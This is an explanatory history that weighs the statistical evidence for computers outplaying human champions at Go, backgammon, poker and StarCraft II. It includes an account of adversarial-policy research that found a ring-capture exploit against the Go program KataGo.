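Lee and AlphaGo played at a Seoul hotel between 9 and 15 March 2016. Google DeepMind announced that the games would use Chinese rules and that each player would have two hours per game, followed by three 60-second countdown periods. Komi, the compensation for the player who moves second, was 7.5 points, and the half point made ties impossible. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Lee Sedol match schedule announced* adds that neither side had a handicap and that the winner would receive $1 million. A member of DeepMind's team placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, and the program ran on Google's servers in the United States.

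DeepMind called each of the five games a "match" in its schedule. In chess terms, AlphaGo won a game on 9 March and the match on 12 March, when it took a 3–0 lead. Under DeepMind's wording, someone who had bet on AlphaGo winning "a match" could have claimed the money three days earlier.

The Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go in South Korea, was more welcoming to AlphaGo than the checkers federations had been to Chinook. It held the press briefing jointly with Google, according to *Google AI vs. Human* (2016), a notice from CBMM, a research centre at MIT. After the match it gave AlphaGo an honorary 9 dan, the highest rank, but no title.

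Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called Lee "a true legend of the game" in the American Go E-Journal. International Business Times (2016) called him "the 18-time world champion", referring to tournaments he had won over his career rather than a title he was defending. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* called him "the best Go player of the last decade". All of these descriptions can be defended. The University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* described him as "considered the world's top-ranked" player, which is harder to defend because the computer scientist Rémi Coulom's list had ranked Ke Jie first since 2014.

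### Why 4–1 was enough for most observers

AlphaGo's 4–1 score against Lee is by itself weak evidence that it was the stronger player. If the two had been equal, AlphaGo would have had about a 19 per cent chance of winning at least four games, since six of the 32 possible sequences of wins and losses give that result. As with Deep Blue in 1997, a short match can't show a modest difference in strength.

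Most observers nonetheless treated the matter as settled, based on more than the score. The LessWrong forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* places Lee "certainly in the top 5" and says that, despite his one win, everybody agreed that the era of human dominance in Go was over.

Professionals could also judge the moves. Each player makes a hundred or more decisions in a game of Go, so experts who study the moves have far more evidence than five results. Lee had predicted that he would win in a landslide, but after the second game he said that AlphaGo had played nearly perfectly and that he had never felt ahead. In the third game he attacked hard and gained little, and the commentators An Younggil and David Ormerod concluded that AlphaGo was "simply stronger than any known human Go player".

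AlphaGo's speed of improvement mattered at least as much. In October experts had found errors in its play against a 2-dan professional, and five months later it was beating Lee. Even if the two had been equal in March, few people would have expected them still to be equal a year later. Such fast improvement is good evidence that human dominance was ending, but weaker evidence that AlphaGo was already the better player that week.

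The last two games gave some reason for doubt. In the fourth, Lee surprised even other top professionals at move 78 with a wedge in the centre of the board. AlphaGo replied badly while still estimating its chance of winning at 70 per cent. A few moves later the estimate collapsed, and the program then played a series of very poor moves and lost. Ormerod suspected a known weakness of tree search, the method such programs use to explore future moves. The search discards lines that look unpromising, and sometimes one of them matters. In the fifth game AlphaGo made what Hassabis called a "bad mistake" early on. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, speculated that it had missed a standard capturing pattern that people learn to recognize. AlphaGo still won, but its errors in both games were of a kind that strong players did not expect from one another.

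### Sixty online games and the match with Ke Jie

Starting on 29 December 2016, a new version of AlphaGo played professionals on Go websites under names that did not identify it, such as Magister and Master. It won 60 games in a row. These games were not a match, because nobody had agreed on a series and the opponents kept changing. Online games are also usually faster than formal ones, which favors a machine.

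The 60 games were the least formal of the four events, but they support the strongest claim about AlphaGo's playing strength and are far better evidence of it than the five games in Seoul. An equal player would win 60 in a row about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A player who won 95 per cent of such games would do it less than 5 per cent of the time, so AlphaGo's true win rate against these opponents was very probably above 95 per cent, which the Elo formula converts to an edge of more than 500 points.

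AlphaGo played Ke at a Go summit in Wuzhen, China, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. Ke was first on Coulom's list and on those of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean associations, so his standing as the best player needed no argument. AlphaGo won the first game by half a point and the other two by resignation. The half-point margin is weak evidence that the first game was close, because AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its probability of winning, not its margin, and would give up points for a safer lead.

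Ke faced a newer version of AlphaGo than the one that had beaten Lee. The Wuzhen version ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialized chips, whereas the earlier one had used more than a thousand processors. DeepMind claimed that the new version was stronger by three handicap stones. "AlphaGo" therefore refers to a series of programs, and the one that beat Lee never played the top-ranked player in a formal match.

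A player equal to Ke would win all three games one time in eight. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, writes that the win over Ke "does not imply that AlphaGo was overall better", an objection she had also made to Deep Blue's 1997 win. She still dates superhuman Go to 2017, because in October of that year DeepMind announced a version that had beaten the Wuzhen version in 89 games out of 100. She argues that if the Wuzhen version could beat Ke in more than 11 per cent of games, the new one would beat him more than half the time.

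The 11 per cent follows from the Elo formula, in which the odds of winning multiply along a chain of opponents:

odds (new version against Ke) = odds (new against Wuzhen version) × odds (Wuzhen version against Ke)

The first factor on the right is 89/11. If the second were 11/89, the product would be 1, an even contest. Ke's three losses make it very unlikely that the second factor was that low, because a player who wins 11 per cent of games would win three in a row about once in 750 attempts.

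This is a much better argument than the 3–0 score alone. It leaves out the 60 online games, which support the same conclusion and would allow a date at the very beginning of 2017. It also assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so that a program that beats another program will do at least as well against people as the other program does. In 2022 researchers built a Go program that badly violates this assumption.

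### How an amateur beat KataGo

When Lee retired in November 2019, he called artificial intelligence "an entity that cannot be defeated". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the researchers' plain-language account, pairs this remark with a 2022 result in which the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a program stronger than AlphaGo.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe how they found the method. KataGo, which anyone can download, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search that checks these suggestions. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and used the output to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal settings.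 Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

Their first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. Some Go players dismissed this as a quirk of one set of rules, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the website MetaFilter. After the researchers blocked premature passes and trained again, the adversary learned to capture stones.

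Connected stones of one color form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. These empty points are the group's liberties. The LessWrong post describes the attack as a recipe that a strong player can follow:

1. Make a small group inside KataGo's territory, with just enough space to survive.
2. Let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and loosely surround the ring from outside.
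3. Fill the ring's liberties one at a time. KataGo will often play elsewhere, because its network rates the ring as safe.
4. Capture the ring.

KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 per cent until a move or so before the capture. KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested an explanation in a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The network passes information only between neighboring points, layer by layer. It can count liberties correctly by adding them up along a chain of stones, but if the chain forms a ring, the count may go round and include the same liberties twice. Large rings that are in danger arise in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training rarely rewarded a better method. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that this was broadly right. He had found that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring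 but kept the other important features.

Wang and colleagues measured KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any person, but it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to the adversary. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

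A 97 per cent score would put the adversary about 600 Elo points above KataGo, and so far above every human. But Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, cautions that the adversary was predicting his moves as if he were KataGo. Even so, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary, a circle that no rating list can represent. The researchers did the same calculation for ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Their adversary, trained only against KataGo, beat it in 3.5 per cent of games. A person who won that often against the world's top player would rank among the best 250.

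Pelrine, a co-author, was a strong amateur whose level the LessWrong post compares to that of an international master in chess. He learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the researchers. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits, and other people later used the attack against several more programs.

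AlphaGo may well have had the same weakness, because these programs follow the design of its successors. DeepMind never released it, so outsiders could not test it.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the repaired version at 4,096 visits.

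Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two later versions of KataGo that had gone through more than twice as much of this training, and added two defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between points that are not adjacent. The researchers trained new or improved attackers against each.

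| Defence | Attack | Visits per move for the defender | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | A new trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
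| The same program | Ring, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* reported the attackers' win rates of 91, 81 and 78 per cent in July 2024 without stating how much KataGo searched, which makes the defences look less effective than they were. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round defence won almost none once KataGo searched eight times as much, and doing well at high search required a different attacker. The defences made attacks take more resources but did not prevent them, and a human expert could repeat several of the new attacks.

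The vision transformer made the same mistake despite being a different type of network, which counts against part of Wu's explanation. Wu had written that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect that the cause is how the programs train. Each learns by playing against itself, so its opponent has the same blind spots and never exploits them. KataGo now supports transformers, and its developers describe them as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. That claim is about ordinary games and does not settle whether transformers resist the attack.

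### Average strength and the worst case

These findings make it awkward to call KataGo superhuman. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that his team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu described strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

A program can have either average strength or worst-case reliability without the other. Average strength is its score against the opponents it normally meets, and worst-case reliability is its score against whichever opponent is most dangerous to it. Suppose a program wins 99.9 per cent of games against ordinary opponents but only 10 per cent against people who know a trick, and one opponent in a thousand knows it. Its overall score falls from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent, which would hardly change its rating. A match against a champion who had never seen the trick would not reveal the weakness.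 In 2016 Lee had only AlphaGo's games against Fan to study.

A program that beats the champion can therefore still lose to humans. But there is a dispute about whether Pelrine's wins were really human ones. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that a computer had found the strategy after extensive training against KataGo. The post's author replied that he would also use a computer to prepare for a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, and that if he won, nobody would say the computer had beaten Carlsen. The commenter answered that preparing by querying a simulated Carlsen millions of times would be a borderline case.

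The author has the stronger argument about Pelrine's own games. Champions have used computers to prepare for years, as Kramnik did for his matches with Fritz. Pelrine played under ordinary conditions on a public server and needed only game records. But a person who lost a ring of stones this way would watch for it in the next game, whereas Pelrine's opponent, KataGo, could not adapt and would repeat the mistake until somebody retrained it.

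A human champion would presumably have weaknesses too, if an opponent could play him millions of times without his learning from the games. No person has had to meet that standard of worst-case reliability. Tseng and colleagues partly answer this objection by also using a lower standard, that a program should not lose through blunders a human would avoid. KataGo failed that standard too, since amateurs easily learn to defend against the ring.

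The same post was originally called *Go has been un-solved*. Its author changed the title after readers objected that "solved" has an exact meaning in games. Schaeffer's team had solved checkers in that sense in 2007, but nobody had solved Go. The attack refuted the claim that these programs were stronger than every human under any fair conditions. It did not overturn the results of 2016 and 2017 or the evidence that programs had overtaken the best professionals in ordinary play by early 2017. But a historian who dated superhuman Go by the stricter claim would have had to withdraw the date in 2022, even though the programs had become stronger in the meantime.

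## Backgammon and poker, where luck can decide a short match

In chess and Go, a weaker player can win a short match by playing better than usual. In backgammon and poker, a weaker player can also win with lucky dice or cards, even if the opponent makes hardly any mistakes.

### The backgammon champion's defeat in 1979

Each backgammon player rolls two dice to move 15 pieces around a board, and the first to bring them all home and then off the board wins. Landing on an opponent's lone piece sends it back to the start. A player who likes their position can offer to double the stake, and the opponent must either accept or concede the game at the old stake. The first player to reach an agreed number of points wins the match.

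On 15 July 1979 in Monte Carlo, the program BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa of Italy 7–1. It was written by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon, who later drew up the Fredkin Prize rules for chess. Villa had become world champion only a day earlier, and according to *The Computers*, an article on a backgammon website, he held the title because he had won the Monte Carlo tournament. Bishop (1979), in the newspaper report *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ*, began by proclaiming the program the new champion and then added, "Well, not exactly." Berliner (1980), in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*, called the match the first defeat of a world champion by a machine in any recognized intellectual activity, but made clear that it was an exhibition with no title at stake.

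Berliner went through the games some weeks later and concluded that "down the line Villa played better" (*Computer Backgammon*, a 1980 article for a general audience). His program had missed the best play in 8 of the 73 positions where it had a choice, though only one of these mistakes caused it trouble. Villa made no serious errors. Berliner also ran the program on the 80 positions where Villa had a choice, and it chose Villa's move 51 times. Of its 29 other moves, one was clearly better than Villa's and seven were clearly worse, and Berliner did not feel he was a strong enough player to judge the rest. He called this a minimal analysis, but his verdict is credible because he had reason to favor his own program.

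The dice helped the program most in two games. In the third game, it accepted a double it should have declined, and it was losing until a run of bad rolls forced Villa to leave pieces exposed. In the fifth and last, it was behind in the race for home but then outrolled Villa by 31 points over 12 turns each. Berliner gives the standard deviation of a single roll as 4.3 points, so the standard deviation of the difference between two sets of 12 rolls is 4.3 × √24, or about 21. A lead of 31 or more would come up about 7 per cent of the time. Even after that, the program had only about a 20 per cent chance of winning, but it rolled a double six and took off its last four pieces. If Villa had won both games and nothing else had changed, he would have been leading 5–3.

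The result should have astonished few people who knew the odds. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would beat a world-class one in about a third of matches to 7 points. Bookmakers in Monte Carlo offered 3 to 2 against the program, implying a 40 per cent chance of winning. A longer match would have been a better test. If every game counted one point, a player with a one-in-three chance of winning a match to 7 would have about a one-in-five chance of winning a match to 25.

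Villa may also have underestimated the program. The organizers had connected it to a robot that got tangled in the stage curtain at the opening ceremony and bumped into things during the event. Journalists who played the program that week lost about 80 per cent of their games, but few of the players knew this.

The 1979 backgammon match is the clearest case of a champion losing to a weaker player. That year is the correct date for a program's win over a reigning champion, but Berliner rated his program only as an advanced intermediate player. Backgammon programs reached the level of world-class tournament players 13 years later, in 1992, with TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM.

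### Why poker researchers report a rate

A hand of Texas hold'em is one deal played to a result, like a single game of chess. Each player gets two private cards, and all players share five cards that the dealer turns face up in stages. Players bet in four rounds, and anyone can fold, which means giving up the hand and any chips already bet. Heads-up poker has two players, and no-limit means that a player can bet all his chips at once.

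Counting hands won is a poor way to score a poker match, because a player can lose many small hands and still come out ahead by winning a few large ones. Counting chips is better, but a few big hands can decide the total. Researchers therefore report the average chips won per hand with a 95 per cent range, as in the calculation for Deep Blue's six games. They usually measure this in milli-big-blinds (mbb), or thousandths of the big blind, which is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand. According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a heads-up player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb a hand, and professionals consider a lead of 50 mbb a hand sizable.

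Their program, DeepStack, played 44,852 hands against professionals in 2016 and won 492 mbb a hand, with a 95 per cent margin of ±220. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so the number needed to bring it down to a target is

hands needed = hands played × (present margin / target margin)²

Establishing a lead of 50 mbb a hand requires a margin of error of no more than 50 mbb. Reducing the margin from 220 to 50 takes 44,852 × (220/50)², or about 870,000 hands. Four professionals each playing 1,500 hands a day would need almost five months.

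One way to save time is to play every deal twice. Two people each play a copy of the program in separate rooms, and the cards that go to the person in one room go to the program in the other. If the program gets the better cards in one room, the person gets them in the other. Adding the two results cancels much of this luck, but some remains because the betting may go differently in the two rooms.

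Another way is to estimate how much of each result was luck and subtract it. Burch and colleagues introduced a technique for this in *AIVAT* (2016). If the program is dealt two aces, and a rough formula estimates that this hand is worth 2 big blinds more than average, AIVAT subtracts 2 big blinds from the program's result. If the program is dealt bad cards, AIVAT adds to the result. It makes similar corrections for the cards dealt later and for the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, because the researchers know the probability of each. It also averages over the other private cards the program could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way.

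The corrections average zero over all possible deals and choices, so they favor neither side even if the formula is inaccurate. A more accurate formula removes more of the luck. Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation to a third, so they needed about a tenth as many hands. A separate test in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) cut the standard deviation by 68 per cent, almost the same amount.

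AIVAT worked even better for DeepStack, whose own estimates of hand values were good.

| | Chips actually won | After AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepStack's win rate, mbb a hand | 492 | 486 |
| 95 per cent margin | ±220 | ±40 |
| Hands needed for a margin of ±50 | about 870,000 | about 29,000 |

The correction barely changed the overall win rate but affected individual results much more. Martin Sturc finished his 3,000 hands about 1,500 big blinds ahead of DeepStack. After AIVAT removed the luck, his estimated result was a loss of 70 mbb a hand, with a margin of ±119. Three of the 11 players who completed 3,000 hands won chips from DeepStack, but none of the 11 was ahead after the correction.

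### Whether Claudico lost or tied

Claudico came from Tuomas Sandholm's research group at Carnegie Mellon. In April and May 2015 it played 80,000 hands of heads-up no-limit at a Pittsburgh casino against Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les, all ranked in the world's top ten at that form of poker. Spice and Watts (2015) report in *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* that the four finished a combined $732,713 ahead in play money, although Les lost $80,482. The big blind was $100, according to The Robot Report, so the humans won 92 thousandths of a big blind (92 mbb) per hand.

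Sandholm called this a "statistical tie" because the lead was not quite large enough to be significant. Card Player put that phrase in quotation marks and headlined its article *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot*. Moravčík and colleagues later wrote that Claudico had lost, and quoted a description of the result as a "huge margin of victory".

The halfway score helps to explain the disagreement. *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) reported that the humans led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands. A reader's comment under Slashdot's *Poker Pros Win Against AI, But Experts Peg Match As Statistical Draw* said that a lead of about 600,000 chips was needed for statistical significance at that stage. The threshold for total chips grows with the square root of the number of hands, so by the end it would have been 600,000 × √(80,000/42,100), or about 827,000. The humans' lead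 grew by only 106,000 in the second half, to about 733,000, which was below that threshold.

A comment is a weak source for the threshold. If the comment is roughly right, though, the humans' win rate of 92 mbb a hand had a margin of error of ±103, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 12 in Claudico's favor to 195 in the humans' favor.

Sandholm was therefore right that the match did not prove the humans stronger, but "tie" was a poor word for it. The best estimate from the match put the humans ahead by nearly twice the margin professionals consider sizable, and almost all of the range had them ahead. By Sandholm's reasoning, Deep Blue's 1997 win would also have been a tie. The two sides also need to agree on the number of hands beforehand. If either could stop when it liked, the humans could have stopped halfway with a statistically significant win.

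Later that year, Brown and Sandholm (2015) made the more modest claim in *Claudico* that their program was the first to compete with the very best humans at no-limit hold'em, and a narrow loss can support that claim.

### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit DeepStack's opponents, 33 self-described professionals from 17 countries. They played online between 7 November and 12 December 2016. Each was supposed to play 3,000 hands, but 22 dropped out early. DeepStack won by an average of 486 mbb a hand, which is more than 20 standard errors above zero, so luck cannot explain its lead.

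But weak or careless play may account for part of the lead. The 22 players who stopped early lost about 740 mbb a hand on average, according to the individual results, close to what they would have lost by folding every time. Two of the 11 who finished lost over 1,000. Only the best three finishers won prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, so a player who fell behind had little reason to concentrate or continue. The six best finishers lost between 70 and 212 mbb a hand, which is a better guide to how DeepStack would have done against strong opponents.

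Sandholm and his doctoral student Noam Brown returned to the Pittsburgh casino in January 2017 with a new program, Libratus. It played 120,000 hands over 20 days and beat all four of its opponents, the heads-up specialists Kim, Les, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Kim and Les had both faced Claudico. Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 147 mbb a hand, and Communications of the ACM gives the statistical significance as 99.98 per cent.

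Libratus changed during the match, as Deep Blue had. Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe a part of the program that computed better replies to the bets its opponents had actually made. The professionals were trying to find weaknesses they could return to, and this part repaired those weaknesses as the match went on. Libratus was designed to make these repairs itself, whereas people had made the changes to Deep Blue.

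DeepStack played before Libratus, but Brown and Sandholm write that no earlier program had defeated "top human players" at heads-up no-limit. The milestone dates to 2016 if professional opponents are enough, or to 2017 if they must be leading specialists. The evidence for 2017 is stronger, because Libratus had better opponents and they all played to the end.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm announced in July 2019, played six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In the main experiment, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After AIVAT was used to reduce the effect of luck, its win rate was 48 mbb a hand, with a standard error of 25. In other experiments, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus, and Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus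 beat both.

| Program | Hands | Human side | Program's win rate (mbb a hand) | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 80,000 | four heads-up specialists | −92 | not significant |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 44,852 | 33 professionals | +486 (after AIVAT) | over 20 standard errors |
| Libratus, 2017 | 120,000 | four heads-up specialists | +147 | 99.98 per cent |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 10,000 | 13 professionals, five at a time | +48 (after AIVAT) | 1.9 standard errors |

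Facebook AI, which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, wrote that poker professionals consider such a margin decisive. The margin is large but uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from about −1 to +97. If Pluribus had been no better than its opponents, it would have done this well about 3 per cent of the time. That is significant in a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was better. It narrowly fails a two-sided test, which also allows for the program being worse and which Moravčík and colleagues used for DeepStack. By the two-sided standard, the result that persuaded people that computers had mastered six-player poker was as much a "statistical tie" as Claudico's loss. However, the games against Elias and Ferguson are additional evidence for Pluribus.

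Scientific American's *Humans Fold* notes that Pluribus had a lower win rate than Libratus or DeepStack, but win rates at different table sizes are hard to compare. A six-player table has the same two compulsory bets as a heads-up game, but each player pays them less often, so a player who folds every hand loses 250 mbb a hand instead of 750. Pluribus's win rate was about 19 per cent of the loss from always folding in its game, and Libratus's was about 20 per cent, which suggests that they were about equally dominant.

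A heads-up program also has a theoretical safeguard that a six-player program lacks. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a strategy called a Nash equilibrium does not lose on average against any opponent if the players alternate seats. DeepStack and Libratus are designed to approximate it. Moravčík and colleagues tested how close DeepStack came by giving an attacking program full access to its betting probabilities. The same attacker had won more than 3,000 mbb a hand from leading programs of the time, but it lost over 350 mbb a hand to DeepStack. Like the attacks on KataGo, this tested worst-case reliability, but it was an easier test because the attacker followed a simple fixed method instead of learning from millions of games.

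With six players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to consistently beat elite professionals. The claim that their program, Pluribus, is superhuman depends on its results against people, which are far fewer than those for Libratus.

### Titles, table size and tired players

None of these four programs played for a title, and the experimenters chose or recruited the opponents, so it would be hard to argue that a computer had beaten the world poker champion. The press usually uses that name for the winner of the World Series of Poker Main Event, a large annual tournament. Fortune (2019) lists two former winners, Ferguson and Greg Merson, among the players Pluribus beat.

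However, a reigning champion would have added little. If it takes hundreds of thousands of hands to establish a good professional's edge, winning one tournament is weak evidence that someone is the best player. Heads-up specialists were harder opponents for Libratus than a tournament winner who rarely played heads-up would have been. The choice of specialists can still be questioned, because Polk and Li, who had won the most from Claudico, did not play Libratus. But each had played Claudico for only 20,000 hands, too few to show reliably that they were better than Kim and Les.

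The Main Event also has many players at each table, so a heads-up win is not a win at the championship game. Brown and Sandholm (2017) defend the heads-up format as producing a clear winner. With more players, two can work together against a third, or one bad player can make a mediocre one look good. Pluribus's wins at six-player tables partly answer the objection, but it did not play in a tournament. In DeepStack's study, both players started every hand with 200 big blinds, so that each hand was a fresh sample of the same game. Nobody tested whether the programs could handle a tournament, where a player keeps his gains and losses from hand to hand and is out when his chips are gone.

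Pay may have affected how hard people tried. The four specialists who played Libratus split $200,000 according to their results, or about $1.67 a hand. Pluribus's opponents split $50,000, which averaged $1 per player per hand, and each player could get between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand. These sums are small beside a big blind of $100, and nobody lost their own money. Still, playing better earned them more, which gave them some reason to try, and the professionals who played Claudico had fans watching online.

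Fatigue is harder to dismiss and may have added to Libratus's margin, but it is unlikely to have decided the winner. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) describes the Libratus match as lasting from morning to evening for 20 days. A tired person plays worse, and Polk observed that Claudico, unlike a human, was never rattled by losing a large bet. But the specialists finished ahead of Claudico at a similar pace, playing about 1,400 hands a day against it and about 1,500 a day against Libratus.

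### Where poker programs stand now

Computers have made the most progress in heads-up limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. The program Polaris beat a team of professionals in 2008, and researchers essentially solved the game in 2015. Heads-up no-limit has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for the same approach, so the evidence of how well programs play it still comes from matches and from attacks like the one on DeepStack.

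The matches of 2016 to 2019 remain the standard examples. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, a May 2026 paper on improving AIVAT, uses Libratus to illustrate how expensive it is to show that a program is superhuman. It also names the DeepStack and Pluribus experiments among AIVAT's landmark applications. Computing Pluribus's basic strategy took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. Paying its human opponents for the 10,000-hand test cost almost 350 times as much.

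## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and bridge, where the game was altered for the match

Between 2018 and 2022, programs beat leading players of the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 and the card game bridge by wide margins. Luck was less of an issue than in poker. People argued instead about whether the programs had played the same game as the champions, because the developers had changed the rules, the controls or the opponents.

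### AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa

StarCraft II is a two-player war game played in real time, without taking turns. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's buildings. Players see only what is near their own units. Each picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units, and most professionals specialize in one.

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals from the club Team Liquid, neither of whom was world champion, and won all ten. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced the results on 24 January. Grzegorz Komincz, who plays as MaNa, was among the ten strongest Protoss players, according to DeepMind. Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, specialised in Zerg but had to play Protoss because AlphaStar had trained only for Protoss against Protoss, on a single map.

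An equal player would win five games in a row about 3 per cent of the time, so the 5–0 score against MaNa is fairly good evidence that AlphaStar was stronger under those conditions. But "AlphaStar" was a group of programs. DeepMind had trained a league of them against one another, and for each game in a series it picked a different one from the most effective mixture. MaNa therefore could not do what Kasparov did in 1996, when he recovered by finding weaknesses in the machine that had beaten him.

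DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. MaNa beat a prototype of it in an exhibition game, though one game is weak evidence. The press had fewer doubts about the original ten games. Stokel-Walker (2019) wrote in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* that AI "now has the better of us" at the game.

### The dispute over speed and sight

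StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). AlphaStar averaged 277, MaNa 390 and TLO 678, which made AlphaStar look slower than both men. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly, and that AlphaStar's effective rate in bursts was sometimes higher than either man's.

An average can hide short bursts of fast play. In a ten-minute game, a player who fights for one minute at 1,000 actions per minute (APM) and plays the other nine at 197 averages 277. Speed matters most in fights, because a fast player can control each unit separately. DeepMind also acknowledged that AlphaStar's actions might be more precise than a person's.

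AlphaStar also had the advantage of reading the details of every visible unit on the map directly, whereas a person has to choose where to point the camera. DeepMind replied that AlphaStar switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much like professional players. It added that a version that had to use the camera was almost as strong, with a rating above 7,000 on an internal scale. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicks, faster reactions or its view of the map.

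This conclusion went further than the evidence. The internal rating was estimated from games between programs, a problem shared by computer chess rating lists, and a person won the one reported game against the camera version. DeepMind's later paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), found that the camera reduced performance.

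The evidence on speed is more favorable to DeepMind. In the same paper's tests, programs trained with a much lower limit on their actions were weaker, but so were programs trained with a higher limit. The researchers suggest that the faster programs perfected small fights instead of learning varied strategies. However, these were also games between programs, and a person may find fast, precise fighting harder to counter than a program does.

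Vinyals and colleagues defend slowing the machine down, although nobody expected Deep Blue to examine positions at human speed. They argue that StarCraft's designers had the limits of human players in mind, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. Earlier programs had issued tens of thousands of actions a minute, which made some strategies useless against them. This is a good reason for a limit if the aim is to compare strategy, but it matters less if the aim is only to find out which side would win. Vinyals and colleagues concede that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in real-time matches between people and computers.

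### Anonymous games under tighter limits

In October 2019, DeepMind's second announcement with the main title *AlphaStar* described a system that played all three races, used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. DeepMind had worked out these limits with professional players and employees of the game's publisher, Blizzard. It compared AlphaStar's actions per minute (APM) with those of people in online games. The peak in this table is the rate that each side exceeded only 0.1 per cent of the time.

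| Race | AlphaStar, average | Humans, average | AlphaStar, peak | Humans, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |

This comparison is much more convincing than the one in January because it includes peaks. AlphaStar still had some physical advantages, such as being able to select any group of units anywhere on the map, though the researchers write that it did not seem to exploit them. TLO wrote that AlphaStar's play under the new limits felt "very fair". By then he was a member of the team and a co-author of the paper, so he was not an independent judge.

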